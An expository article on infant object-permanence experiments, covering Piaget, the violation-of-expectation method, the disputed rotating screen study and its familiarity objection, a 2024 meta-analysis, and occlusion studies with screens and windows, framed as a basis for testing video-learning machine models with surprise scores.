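# Infant Experiments on Hidden Objects as Tests for Machine Learning Models

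## Object permanence and how surprise is measured

Object permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight. An adult who sees a ball roll under a sofa assumes the ball is still there. Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about when infants develop this expectation. Since 1985, much of the work has relied on short scenes in which an object goes behind a screen and then does something either possible or impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, researchers usually infer that they expected something else. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have adapted these scenes to test computer models that learn from video.

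Two other principles often come up alongside object permanence. Continuity is the principle that an object moves along an unbroken path. Solidity is the principle that two solid objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time. Occlusion means that one object wholly or partly hides another from the viewer. A test of solidity can also test object permanence, because an infant who is surprised to see one object pass through a second, hidden one must suppose that the hidden object is still there, in a definite spot. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) treated permanence as inseparable from the rest of what an infant knows about how objects behave.

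### Piaget's claim

The question in its modern form comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who observed his own three children and published his findings in the 1930s. If an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth while a 6-month-old watches, the infant does not try to get it back. Yet the same infant can lift a cloth, grasp a toy, and retrieve a toy that sticks out from under its cover. Infants start pulling the cloth away to reach a completely hidden toy at about 8 or 9 months. Piaget concluded that for younger infants, the hidden toy no longer exists. Baillargeon and colleagues quote his description of the object as "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes".

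Piaget knew that younger infants sometimes seemed to act as if an object still existed when they couldn't see it. Even in the first month, infants look at a thing, look away, and look back to it. From about 4 months, they follow a moving object with their eyes and, if they lose it, look further along its path. If they drop something out of view, they stretch an arm after it. Piaget thought the infant was only continuing or repeating an action that had made the object appear before, because when the action failed, the infant tried nothing else. A 9-month-old whose ball has rolled behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or grope behind it. Piaget took this willingness to switch methods as a sign that the infant now understood the ball to exist independently of the infant's actions.

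Even then, Piaget thought the concept was unfinished, and that it took roughly the first 18 months of life to mature. Infants who have found a toy at one hiding place often search there again after watching someone hide it at a second place. *Object Concept* (Johnson, 2020) reports that psychologists have reproduced this error hundreds of times in infants of 8 to 12 months. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) list a series of independent replications of the basic search failure. But later researchers disputed the inference that infants who do not search for a hidden object do not believe it exists.

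### Bower's tracking studies

To get a toy from under a cloth, an infant has to perform one action to make a second one possible. Piaget's own work on movement had found that infants begin to combine actions this way at about 9 months, which is also when they start searching for hidden objects. In 1974, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower inferred that younger infants might fail to search because of motor limitations alone, and that a fair test of object permanence therefore could not require searching.

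By then Bower had been building such tests for years, most of them based on where infants looked. An object moved along a track, passed behind a screen in the middle and came out on the other side. Bower recorded whether infants looked to the far side before the object got there, and whether an unexpected reappearance disrupted their tracking. Two-month-olds anticipated the reappearance. According to Bremner (2005), their tracking was disrupted when the object came out too soon but not when it came out in a different shape. Five-month-olds looked back at the screen if a different object emerged, as though looking for the first one. They also reached for an object after Bower hid it by switching off the lights.

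Bower, Broughton and Moore (1971) argued in *Development of the object concept* that infants track a moving object as an object only from about 16 weeks. Wishart's thesis, *The Development of the Object Concept in Infancy* (1979), which Bower supervised, describes the mistakes behind this view. When a moving object stopped in plain view, a 12-week-old would stop with it, then look further along the path it would have taken. If an object had repeatedly moved from the centre to the right and then went left, the infant looked right. Bower proposed that young infants identify an object either by its place or by its path and put the two together only at around 5 months. Wishart also concluded from an experiment with transparent cups that motor difficulty could not fully explain the search errors.

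Two groups, Muller and Aslin in 1978 and Meicler and Gratch in 1980, failed to reproduce the tracking results. Even when infants did look ahead to the far side of the screen, their behavior had simpler explanations than a belief that the hidden object still existed. A follower of Piaget could say that the infants were merely continuing an eye movement they had already begun. In 1976 Goldberg proposed that infants who watch an object move back and forth learn a sequence, first something on the left and then something on the right, without connecting the two.

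Later eye-movement records count against the first of these explanations. Bertenthal (2007) points out that when the object disappears, infants' eyes usually stop at the edge of the screen and then jump to the other side in one or two quick movements, rather than gliding on smoothly. This is consistent with Goldberg's explanation, since an infant who had learned a sequence would also stop and jump. Meltzoff and Moore (2009) add, in *Numerical identity and the development of object permanence*, that an infant might recognise the emerging object as the same one that went in, and even predict where it will come out, without supposing that it was anywhere in between.

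Tracking was also limited as a measure. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) observe that early search, whether by eye or by hand, works best when an object moves smoothly and reappears where one would predict. It often fails when the object changes speed or goes somewhere new, even if an observer could work out the new place by following the object's continuous path. An infant's failure to track may therefore be weak evidence about whether the infant expects objects to move continuously. Bower was still right that researchers needed a test that didn't involve searching, and his argument remained relevant longer than the experiments did.

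### The violation-of-expectation test, step by step

In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tested object permanence with a screen that seemed to rotate through a box hidden behind it. Bower and his critics had already used impossible events, but Baillargeon and her colleagues introduced the use of looking time to measure the response to them. Looking time is how long an infant watches before looking away. According to *What's in a look?* (Aslin, 2007), some form of it is the most common behavioural measure in infant research, and by the 1980s it already had a good record in studies of perception. A violation-of-expectation test compares responses to a possible event and a closely matched impossible one.

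The rules vary slightly between laboratories, but those in Baillargeon's *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (1987) are typical. The infant sits on a parent's lap in front of a small stage and is first habituated by seeing the same event repeatedly until interest drops. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for 2 consecutive seconds after looking for at least 5 seconds in total, or when total looking reaches 60 seconds. Habituation continues until looking time over three consecutive trials is half or less of what it was over the first three, or until the infant has completed nine trials. The possible and impossible events then alternate for up to four pairs, with half the infants seeing the impossible event first. The same look-away rule ends each test trial.

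Several precautions keep the adults from influencing the result. The parent closes their eyes during the test trials. Two observers watch the infant through peepholes and hold down a button whenever the infant looks at the stage, but they cannot see the events and do not know their order.

A possible and an impossible event can never match in every respect, because the violation usually changes what there is to see. Researchers therefore add a control condition that keeps the visible difference but removes the violation. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an example from an experiment on falling that Needham and Baillargeon published in 1993. A gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and in both cases the box stayed where it was. Infants of 4.5 months looked longer at the box in mid-air. The difference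 disappeared when the hand held the box in the same two positions and never let go, which suggests that the infants were not simply more interested in the sight of a box in mid-air.

If the controls give the expected results, researchers infer that the infants had the expectation in question, applied it to the scene, and noticed that the outcome violated it. They call this "surprise", meaning only that the infant detected a mismatch. The word is slightly misleading because infants seldom make a surprised face at these events and are more likely to go still or look sober.

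Equal looking at the two events is harder to interpret. An infant may know that objects keep their height but fail to register the height of this one, or may find an explanation for the apparent violation and lose interest. Infants also sometimes look longer at possible events. At 7.5 months, for example, they look longer at a box resting on a narrow support under its middle third, because they expect a box to need more support than that. The test measures what infants expect, and some of their expectations are wrong, so many researchers now speak of expected and unexpected events instead of possible and impossible ones.

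### Novelty and violated expectation

A violation-of-expectation test looks much like an ordinary novelty test and is easy to confuse with one. In a novelty test, the researcher habituates infants to event A and then shows them A and B. If they look longer at B, they can tell the two apart. This difference depends on habituation, since without it neither event would interest them more than the other. In a violation-of-expectation test, infants already have the expectation or form it from information given beforehand. Trials before the test serve other purposes, and the falling-box experiment had none.

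Margoni and colleagues sort these earlier trials by purpose. Introduction trials show parts of the coming event so that the infant can take them in and then concentrate on the part that matters. Modulation trials supply a fact that makes one of the test events impossible. For example, once infants have seen a medium-sized cylinder knock a toy bug halfway along a track, a small cylinder ought not to knock it further. Hint trials, usually given to a control group, reveal how the trick could work. For example, infants might see a toy mouse behind each of two screens before a mouse seems to get from one screen to the other without crossing the gap. Infants who have seen the hint should no longer be surprised.

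The cleanest designs separate novelty from violation of expectation by making the expected event new and the unexpected event familiar. In 1995, Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to join a large one. After the infants had habituated to the jump, the experimenters removed the barrier. The small circle then either went straight across, which was new, or made the same jump as before, which was no longer needed. Infants looked longer at the familiar jump, whereas a preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the straight path.

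Not every experiment is so well controlled, and critics have long argued that much of the longer looking is explained by perceptual novelty (a visible difference from what the infant saw before) or some other feature of the display. In 2022 Paulus urged infant researchers to abandon the method. Stahl and Kibbe, in *Great expectations*, replied that critics tend to challenge one experiment at a time, with a different explanation for each, and overlook the agreement across many experiments and measures. They cite work in which infants who saw a toy car that seemed to pass through a wall later banged the car, while infants who saw an object that seemed to float preferred to drop it. Novelty alone does not explain why the infants chose the action that fit the violation. Still, both this reply and the review by Margoni and colleagues come from people who use the method, one of whom helped to invent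 it. A good overall record for the method also does not make up for a poor control in a particular experiment, and Stahl and Kibbe accept that some results may have a perceptual explanation.

### Where the expectations might come from

If young infants do expect hidden objects to persist, it remains open how they come to do so. There are three main accounts. Nativists hold that infants are born with a small core of knowledge about objects, including their persistence and solidity, on which later learning builds. Their chief evidence is that infants succeed in the experiments at ages when they have barely begun to handle things. Johnson, who leans towards a developmental explanation, counters that newborns respond only to the visible parts of a rod that moves behind a box, whereas 4-month-olds treat it as one connected rod. The second account holds that infants learn mostly by watching. Meltzoff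 and Moore propose that infants start with a disposition to identify things by place and path, and gradually learn from seeing the same thing vanish and return that it was somewhere in the meantime. The third account, Piaget's, holds that infants learn through action. A more modest form of it has some recent support from Soska, Adolph and Johnson (2010), who studied 28 infants between 4.5 and 7.5 months old. They found, in *Systems in Development*, that the ability to perceive the unseen back of an object emerges together with sitting unaided and exploring objects by hand and eye. These accounts are often combined. A researcher may think persistence is innate and still hold, as Baillargeon does, that infants learn piecemeal which properties of an object matter in which kind of event.

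### From looking time to a surprise score

Researchers can't measure how long a machine learning model looks at a scene, so in violation-of-expectation tests they replace looking time with a surprise score, a number computed from the model for each video. Usually, the model receives the opening of a scene and predicts what follows, and the score is the error between its prediction and the actual continuation. If the error is reliably larger for the impossible video than for the matched possible video, researchers count this as evidence that the model has learned the principle that the impossible video violates.

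Stahl and Kibbe describe the infant's response as the detection of a prediction error, which makes it more reasonable to measure a model's prediction error in place of looking time. Researchers who test models do not have to deal with fussy infants, peepholes or the look-away rule, but they still need matched events and controls. A prediction error can grow for reasons unrelated to object permanence, such as an abrupt change in the picture that would be hard to predict in any video. Researchers must also decide which of the model's predictions to compare with the video and how to turn the differences into a single number. Infant researchers do not face this choice in the same form, because the infant determines how long to look.

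## The rotating screen experiment and the dispute over it

The rotating screen experiment brought looking time into the study of object permanence, and it is the experiment that critics have examined most carefully. Psychologists often call it the drawbridge experiment because its screen swings up and over like a drawbridge. Nobody disputes that the infants looked longer at the impossible event, in which the screen moved through space where a hidden box should have stopped it. They may have looked longer because they expected the box to stop the screen, or because they were drawn to a movement they had watched several times but not finished taking in.

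### The 1985 experiment

Baillargeon and colleagues tested 21 infants who were on average 5 months and 12 days old. A wooden screen, hinged to the floor of a small stage, lay flat with its free edge towards the infant. It rotated 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back. The infants watched this movement on an otherwise empty stage until they habituated, usually after about seven trials. The experimenters then placed a yellow box with red stars behind the screen and gave each infant two 3-second looks at it.

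In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone, then came back and revealed the box in its original place. The trick required two identical stages and a one-way mirror. When the screen reached the box, the experimenters switched the lights so that the infant saw a reflection of the other stage, where a second experimenter held a matching screen at the same angle with no box in its way. Adults who did not know about the mirror noticed only a flicker. The habituation trials also used both stages, so the infants had already seen the flicker before the test.

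The impossible event repeats the half-turn that the infants have already seen, while the possible event contains a shorter movement that is new to them. An infant who has forgotten about the box, or thinks it no longer exists, should therefore look longer at the shorter turn. Yet the infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event came first. If infants had no preference, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about four times in ten thousand (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). Baillargeon and colleagues published the looking times only as a graph.

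Infants might prefer a bigger movement. To check this, the researchers showed 22 other infants the same two turns with the box behind the screen but off to one side, where neither turn would hit it. These infants had no overall preference. On the first pair of trials, however, those who saw the full turn first looked longer at it. They may have done so only because it came first, though the infants who saw the short turn first showed no reliable preference.

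### Younger infants and fast habituators

In 1987, Baillargeon repeated the experiment with 24 infants of about 4.5 months. She replaced the mirror with a platform that lowered the box out of the way once the screen had hidden it. The platform moved in every event, including those without a box, so that its sound could not influence the infants. The box was taller, so the screen stopped at 112 degrees in the possible event. Half the infants were controls who saw the screen make the same turns without a box. Baillargeon preferred this control to one with a box at the side, because infants who look equally at two events may just be staring at the box.

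The 4.5-month-olds looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds on average and at the possible one for 17.7. The control infants looked at the two screen rotations for about the same amount of time.

Baillargeon then tested 40 infants between 3.5 and 4 months old and found no overall preference. She noticed in the data that the infants who had habituated quickly, in six or seven trials, behaved like the older ones, while those who took eight or nine trials or never met the criterion did not. Splitting a sample after seeing the results can produce patterns from noise, so she repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and applied the same split. This time the hidden object was a Mr. Potato Head, which most infants liked better than the box, and the possible turn was 135 degrees. There was still no overall preference, but the fast habituators again looked longer at the impossible event.

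| Infants in the experiments by Baillargeon | Full turn (seconds) | Shorter turn (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months, box in the path (12) | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4.5 months, no box (12) | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3.5 months, box in the path, fast habituators (9) | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3.5 months, box in the path, slow habituators (11) | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3.5 months, no box, fast habituators (7) | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3.5 months, no box, slow habituators (12) | 20.3 | 18.3 |
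| Repeat at 3.5 months, toy in the path, fast habituators (12) | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| Repeat at 3.5 months, toy in the path, slow habituators (12) | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The replication makes the split much more credible, but the groups are small and the effect at this age appears in only half the infants. Baillargeon concluded that at least some infants between 3.5 and 4 months expect a hidden object to persist. She suggested that the slow habituators, who were fussier during the test, may have been tired or bored.

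### The familiarity objection

In 1988, the psychologists Hunter and Ames reviewed evidence that infants who have spent only a little time with something often prefer to keep looking at it, and switch to something new once they have taken the first thing in. This affects the rotating screen experiment more than most, because its main safeguard was to make the impossible movement the familiar one. That guards against the possibility that infants looked longer at the impossible movement because they preferred novelty, but not that they did so because they preferred the familiar.

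Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, turned this objection into a model that they could test. Suppose that an infant's looking time starts from a general level L, which three quantities then raise or lower:

- CS, for the screen, is added if the screen's movement differs from the one in habituation and subtracted if it is the same. A positive CS means that the infant prefers a new movement, and a negative CS means that the infant prefers the old one.
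- CB does the same for the presence or absence of the block (their version of the box).
- P, for surprise, is added if the event is impossible and subtracted if it is possible.

For infants who have habituated to the full turn with no block, the model predicts:

- impossible event: L − CS + CB + P
- possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference between the two is 2P − 2CS, so infants will look longer at the impossible event if it surprises them (P is positive), but also if they feel no surprise and prefer the familiar turn (CS is negative). The two test events from 1985 cannot separate these explanations on their own.

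Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants of about 5.5 months, 12 to each of three events: the full turn alone, the short turn up to a block, and the full turn through the block. Every infant then saw all three events, plus the short turn with no block, once each. The average looking times, in seconds, were:

| Habituation event | Test: full turn, no block | Test: short turn, block | Test: full turn through block | Test: short turn, no block |
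|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full turn, no block | 11.0 | 18.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Short turn, block | 20.4 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 16.4 |
| Full turn through block | 13.3 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 20.1 |

Averaged over the three groups, infants looked at the impossible event for 14.9 seconds and at the other three events for 14.9, 15.6 and 16.9 seconds. These averages show no sign that impossibility lengthened looking, and adding P to the model did not improve its fit. Infants looked longest when both the turn and the block had changed since habituation. Of the two test events from 1985, shown in the top row, infants looked longer at the possible one, though not reliably.

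The researchers also examined how quickly infants lost interest in the impossible event when it was the habituation event. These infants took 6.75 trials to habituate, against 7.50 and 7.58 in the other groups, and looked for less time in total (170 seconds, against 244 and 243). Bogartz and colleagues ask why, if the event is surprising, it is not surprising the first time. A defender could answer that the turning screen is so odd that infants need to get used to it before they can notice anything else. Baillargeon gave this reason for habituating them to it. The answer is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

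Bogartz and colleagues sorted the infants who had habituated to the full turn into seven who preferred a new movement and five who preferred the familiar one, and they report that the five reproduced the 1985 result. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they sorted the infants by their looking times on the test trials themselves. An infant who looks longer at full turns in general will usually look longer at the full turn through the block, so the sorting makes the match much more likely. They did show that the differences between infants were larger than chance would produce, but that doesn't address this problem.

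Their second experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the amount of familiarity. They showed 52 infants one of the two turns, with no block, for either three or seven trials. After three trials the infants preferred the familiar turn, and the average CS was −3.4 seconds for those who had seen the full turn and −4.3 for those who had seen the short one. After seven trials the averages were 0.6 and 3.8. Among infants who had seen the full turn, three trials produced the classic result of longer looking at the impossible event, and seven trials reversed it, with longer looking at the possible event.

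This shows that a preference for the familiar can look like surprise in the rotating screen experiment. It is less clear whether it did so in 1985. The infants in that study took 7.35 trials on average to habituate, and Bogartz and colleagues found that the familiarity preference was gone after about that many. To explain the original result, they have to suppose that most of the 1985 infants were slower to take in the screen than the infants they tested themselves.

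### Three more studies from the critics

Bogartz and colleagues also describe two related studies that complicate the objection. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) left out habituation, and infants still looked longer at the impossible event. A preference for a familiar turn cannot explain this, since no turn was familiar. But in a second experiment, with no block on the stage, infants also looked longer at a turn of 180 degrees than at one of 112 degrees. Rivera and her colleagues concluded that infants simply like to watch more movement.

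This explanation differs from that of Bogartz and colleagues, and their data do not support it. During habituation, the infants in their study looked almost exactly as long at the full turn as at the short turn to the block, and after familiarisation, their earlier experience determined which turn they preferred. The two findings may still be compatible. Bogartz and colleagues suggest that infants compare an event with what they have just seen if they can, and otherwise respond to features such as the amount of movement.

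Schilling (2000) familiarised infants with either the full turn or the short turn. Those who had seen the full turn looked longer at the impossible event, as in 1985, while those who had seen the short turn looked longer at the possible event. The second result is hard to explain by surprise, because the full turn through the block was both new and impossible for those infants. But the reversal shows only that familiarity outweighed any surprise, not that there was none. In the model, the difference in looking for infants who have seen the short turn should be 2P + 2CS, and a large enough preference for the familiar makes this negative even if P is above zero.

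Cashon and Cohen (2000), in *Eight-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Possible and Impossible Events*, used computer animations instead of a real screen. They habituated 48 infants to one of four events, in which the screen made a full or short turn with or without a block, and tested them on all four. The infants responded to perceptual novelty, and the researchers found no evidence that impossibility mattered. They allowed up to 20 habituation trials and separately analysed the infants who never met the criterion, who preferred familiar events. Critics charged that this result was inconsistent with studies in which familiarity preferences followed only a few trials. Bogartz et al. (2000), in *Reply to Baillargeon, Aslin, and Munakata*, argued that infants can be incompletely familiarised after many trials as well as after few.

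The null result with this display at 8 months is weak evidence that 4-month-olds lack object permanence. At 8 months, infants are starting to search for hidden toys, and even Piaget would have expected some of them to treat a hidden object as still there. They may not have responded to the impossible event because they did not see the animation as a solid screen meeting a solid block. Cashon and Cohen claim only that the original results are not "definitive evidence" of object permanence in very young infants.

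Cohen (2004), in *Uses and misuses of habituation and related preference paradigms*, discusses the difficulty of knowing whether infants who are only partly familiar with a stimulus should prefer it or a new one. An explanation that allows either preference can fit nearly any result unless someone predicts the direction of the preference beforehand. The comparison of three trials with seven included such a prediction, but the claim about what most infants preferred in 1985 did not.

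### What the replies answer

If infants looked longer at the full turn only because they like bigger movements, infants in the control conditions from the 1980s should have looked longer at it too. They did not, which rebuts that explanation, at least for infants who had already habituated to the full turn.

They also answer more of the familiarity objection than the critics' discussion suggests. In the model, looking times for the two turns should differ by −2CS when there is no box, since nothing impossible happens. The control group therefore measures the effect of familiarity directly. At 4.5 months, the difference was 15.1 − 16.2, or −1.1 seconds, in the control group and 11.5 seconds among infants who saw the box in the path. Subtracting the control difference leaves 12.6 seconds that a preference for the familiar turn does not explain. This calculation assumes that the box did not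 change the infants' preference for the familiar turn, and each group had only 12 infants.

The same subtraction for the first group in the experiment by Bogartz and colleagues, also 12 infants, gives −1.7 seconds. So the two laboratories disagree about what infants do as well as how to interpret it. The procedures differed in ways that might matter. Baillargeon let the infants handle the box before the experiment and showed each test event up to four times. Bogartz and colleagues showed each event once, with a block that the infants had seen only briefly. Infants who hardly know the block is there may not care what the screen does to it, but nobody has shown that this explains the discrepancy.

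The results from the fast habituators are ambiguous. Baillargeon thought these infants processed the events efficiently, which should have made them the least likely to want more of the familiar turn. But they had also seen less of it. In her first experiment with 3.5-month-olds, fast habituators looked at the screen for a total of 181 seconds during habituation, compared with 255 for slow habituators. A critic could argue that the fast group still preferred the familiar turn while the slow group was beginning to prefer the new one. The control results count against this explanation, because fast habituators who saw no box looked slightly longer at the shorter turn, but there were only seven such infants.

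A more direct reply is to remove the earlier trials. Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) showed 4-month-olds only the test events. The infants looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a screen too narrow to hide it or inside a container too narrow to hold it. Without habituation or familiarisation trials, the infants had no familiar event to prefer, so the familiarity objection fails for these displays. The experiments don't explain why infants looked longer at the rotating screen, which involves a different event. Removing the earlier trials also does not by itself control for visible differences between the test events, as Rivera and her colleagues had shown with the screen.

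None of these replies rules out an explanation that Meltzoff and Moore proposed in 1998. When the screen lies flat on the far side in the impossible event, the infant can see that the box is missing from its place. An infant who remembers the box there may look longer because the scene no longer matches the memory. This requires the infant to remember what was there, but not to believe that the box continued to exist behind the screen. Removing the box from the control condition cannot test this explanation, because there is then no box to go missing. Bogartz and colleagues object that it cannot be the whole explanation either, because it does not explain why the number of familiarisation trials matters so much. Meltzoff accepted that the original explanation did not predict such a large effect.

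The rotating screen experiment alone is weak evidence for object permanence at 3.5 to 5.5 months. The controls make it unlikely that a familiarity preference alone explains Baillargeon's data, but other laboratories did not get the same pattern when they varied what infants had seen first. Displays that do not share this weakness are better evidence for early object permanence. The same ambiguity arises with V-JEPA, a video model trained without object labels.

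### The meta-analysis

Disputes over single experiments leave open whether novelty and familiarity explain looking times across the field, and Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that their review is not neutral between theories. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled data from 76 experiments with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They registered their plan before analysing the data and included unpublished work.

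For every experiment they took three consecutive trials: the last habituation or familiarisation trial, the first expected test event and the first unexpected one. They measured two effects:

- the expectation effect: looking at the unexpected event minus looking at the expected event
- the perceptual novelty effect: looking at the expected event minus looking at the last trial before the test

The expected event always looked at least somewhat different from what came before, so the perceptual novelty effect measures infants' response to a visible change that violates no expectation. Kunin and colleagues included only experiments in which the expected event was at least as visually novel as the unexpected one. This excluded experiments in which infants could have looked longer at the unexpected event merely because it was visually more novel.

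The expectation effect was 0.290 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.372) and the perceptual novelty effect was 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369), both in units of the spread in looking times. These effects were about 2.1 and 1.7 seconds, and the difference between them was not significant. Infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 62 of the 76 experiments had an effect in that direction. This is good evidence that the effect is more than noise from small samples, but its modest size matters when comparing infants with models.

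The signs of publication bias were mixed. Expectation effects were larger in less precise experiments, which would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. A separate test for a surplus of statistically significant results found no clear problem. Kunin and colleagues corrected the estimate in two ways and got 0.166 and 0.228. The effect stayed positive under both corrections, but the lower estimate is little more than half the original.

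The two effects also had different predictors. Experiments that habituated infants had larger perceptual novelty effects than those that showed a fixed number of trials, but the expectation effect was about the same in both. Studies of older infants had smaller expectation effects, but perceptual novelty effects showed no such trend. The age difference may arise because researchers tend to design harder experiments for older infants. Among individual infants, those who habituated in fewer trials responded more strongly to perceptual novelty but not to violated expectations. Kunin and colleagues regard this last pattern as their strongest evidence that the two responses are independent.

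Part of the link between habituation and perceptual novelty may be an artefact of the measures. Habituation trials stop when looking has fallen to a low level. Some of that fall is due to chance, so the next look will tend to be longer even if nothing changes. The last habituation trial is used to calculate the perceptual novelty effect but not the expectation effect. Such a link could therefore arise even if infants process the two kinds of event in the same way.

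This criticism does not undermine the finding that habituation and the expectation effect were not linked. If incompletely habituated infants look longer at unexpected events because those events are familiar, the expectation effect should be larger among them. In the experiments with a fixed number of trials, Kunin and colleagues compared infants who would have met a standard habituation criterion with infants who would not, and found practically no difference in the expectation effect. It also made no difference whether the expected event was visibly newer than the unexpected one or only equally new. These results count against the familiarity objection as a general explanation of longer looking.

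That does not settle the matter for hidden objects, because the meta-analysis includes so few experiments on them. Of the 76 experiments that Kunin and colleagues list, only about nine concern how physical objects behave. Most of the others concern people or animated figures pursuing goals. The clearest case of a hidden object is a 2005 study by Luo and Baillargeon in which a cylinder passes behind a screen and either appears or fails to appear in a gap. It contributes two groups totaling 16 infants, less than 1% of the total in the meta-analysis. An unpublished experiment on solidity may also involve a hidden object. The meta-analysis includes none of the rotating screen studies, either Baillargeon's or her critics'.

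Kunin and colleagues found no difference between experiments on objects and experiments on agents, which gives some reason to extend the result. But one of the two groups had so few experiments that the comparison could easily miss a difference. The researchers also needed the average and variance for each of the three trials. Several papers that reported familiarity preferences did not provide these, so the sample lacks some of the evidence most favourable to the critics.

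ManyBabies 5, a collaboration between many infant laboratories, addresses the dispute's underlying question of when infants prefer familiar stimuli and when they prefer new ones. It plans to test Hunter and Ames's model, in which the preference depends on the infant's age, the complexity of the stimulus and how long the infant has had to look at it. If the model holds up, researchers could predict whether a partly familiarised infant should prefer the familiar or the new stimulus. In 2000, both sides mostly had to infer this preference from the looking times they were trying to explain.

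## What infants expect of objects that pass behind a screen

In the rotating screen experiment, the screen moves while the hidden box stays still. In most later experiments, the object moves, usually passing behind a fixed screen and coming out on the other side. Researchers can then test whether infants predict when the object should be visible and whether anything behind the screen should stop it. In many of these experiments, the object's visible movement is identical in the possible and impossible events, so a preference for a particular movement cannot explain why infants look longer at one of them. The results also suggest that infants expect hidden objects to persist well before they can work out what those objects should do.

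### Two screens with a gap between them

In the least demanding of these events, infants don't have to measure or compare anything. Aguiar and Baillargeon (1999) habituated 2.5-month-olds to a toy Minnie Mouse that slid back and forth along a track, disappearing behind a screen in the middle and reappearing on the other side. Only the screen changed in the test events. In the possible event, it had a window in its upper half, too high for the mouse to be seen through it. In the impossible event, the whole middle of the screen was missing, which left two screens with a gap between them. The mouse disappeared behind one screen and came out from behind the other without appearing in the gap. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

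To test whether the infants simply preferred the sight of two screens, the experimenters ran a control in which they lowered the screen or screens at the start of each trial to reveal two identical mice. The one-screen and two-screen displays differed as much as before, but the infants now looked about equally at both. They seem to have understood that one mouse stayed to the left of the gap and the other to the right.

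### Windows in the screen

In another experiment with 2.5-month-olds, a strip along the top of the screen joined its two halves, turning the gap into a low window. The mouse should still have been fully visible as it passed, and it still failed to appear. This time infants looked equally long at the low-window and high-window events. Aguiar and Baillargeon inferred that infants of this age have a very simple rule: an object is hidden when it is behind something and visible when it is not. Infants treat a screen with a window as one screen, so they expect it to hide whatever goes behind it.

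If infants follow this rule, some ordinary events should surprise them. Baillargeon (2002), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Infancy*, describes an experiment that she and Yuyan Luo designed to test this. Infants of 2.5 months first watched a cylinder pass behind a single wide screen. They then saw it pass behind two separate screens and behind two screens joined at the top by a short strip. For one group, the cylinder appeared in the gap every time, as it should, and these infants looked longer when the screens were joined. For the other group, the cylinder never appeared in the gap, and these infants looked longer when the screens were separate. Because the result reversed between the groups, a general preference for either display cannot explain it.

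Baillargeon compares the infants' mistake to that of a child who has learned the past-tense rule and says "goed". She also uses the mistake to argue against a 1997 proposal by Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker that infants store something like videotapes of events they have seen, compare each new event with the closest match, and look longer when the two differ. Infants must often have seen things pass behind objects with openings, so Baillargeon asks why such an ordinary event would fail to match.

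That objection is good if infants compare the event with everyday life, but weaker if they compare it with what they saw a minute earlier, when a single screen hid the cylinder completely. The joined screens look more like that screen than the separate ones do. An infant who merely expected a similar screen to hide the cylinder again would look longer when it appeared between joined screens, and might look longer at the separate screens in the other condition because they were less familiar. The result therefore shows that young infants form expectations about when an object will be visible, but not that they had a rule about occlusion before the experiment.

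At about 3 months, infants begin to look longer when the mouse does not appear in a low window in the screen. Aguiar and Baillargeon (2002), in *Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects*, found this change by repeating the low-window experiment with slightly older infants. A low window is harder for infants than a gap between two screens because they have to notice an opening in a single screen. They do not have to compare heights, however, since anything that slides along the floor behind the opening must come into view.

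### Tall rabbits and tall carrots

A high window requires infants to compare an object's height with the window's position, because a tall object should appear in it and a short one should not. In 1987, Baillargeon and Graber showed 5.5-month-olds a tall toy rabbit and a short one moving behind a screen. The tall rabbit was about as tall as the screen, and the short one was about half that height. After four such trials, the experimenters used a screen with a window in its upper half, and neither rabbit appeared in it. Infants looked longer at the event with the tall rabbit.

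Baillargeon and DeVos (1991) found the same with toy carrots at 3.5 months. Infants looked longer at a tall carrot than at a short one when the screen had a window in which the tall carrot should have appeared but did not. They had looked about equally at the two carrots when the screen had no window, so they did not simply prefer the tall one. Infants of 3 months looked equally at the two carrots even when the screen had a window. Baillargeon's interpretation is that these younger infants already expected hidden objects to persist, but did not yet take height into account when predicting what a screen would hide.

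### Explaining an event away

In both experiments, the effect disappeared when infants were first given a hint. Before the rabbits began to move, a control group saw two motionless trials, one with a tall rabbit on each side of the screen and one with a short rabbit on each side. Margoni and colleagues report that these infants then looked equally at both test events, which were the same ones the other infants saw. The 3.5-month-olds who had seen pairs of carrots also looked equally at both events. With two tall rabbits, the event is no longer puzzling, because one goes behind the screen from the left and stops before the window, and the other comes out on the right.

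This is some of the best evidence that infants do more than react to the sight of the test event. The hint does not change that event, and it involves the tall and short rabbits equally, so it should not make infants tired of the tall one in particular. However, the evidence depends on finding no difference in looking, which can happen for many reasons. For example, infants who had seen four rabbits might have paid less attention to which one was moving.

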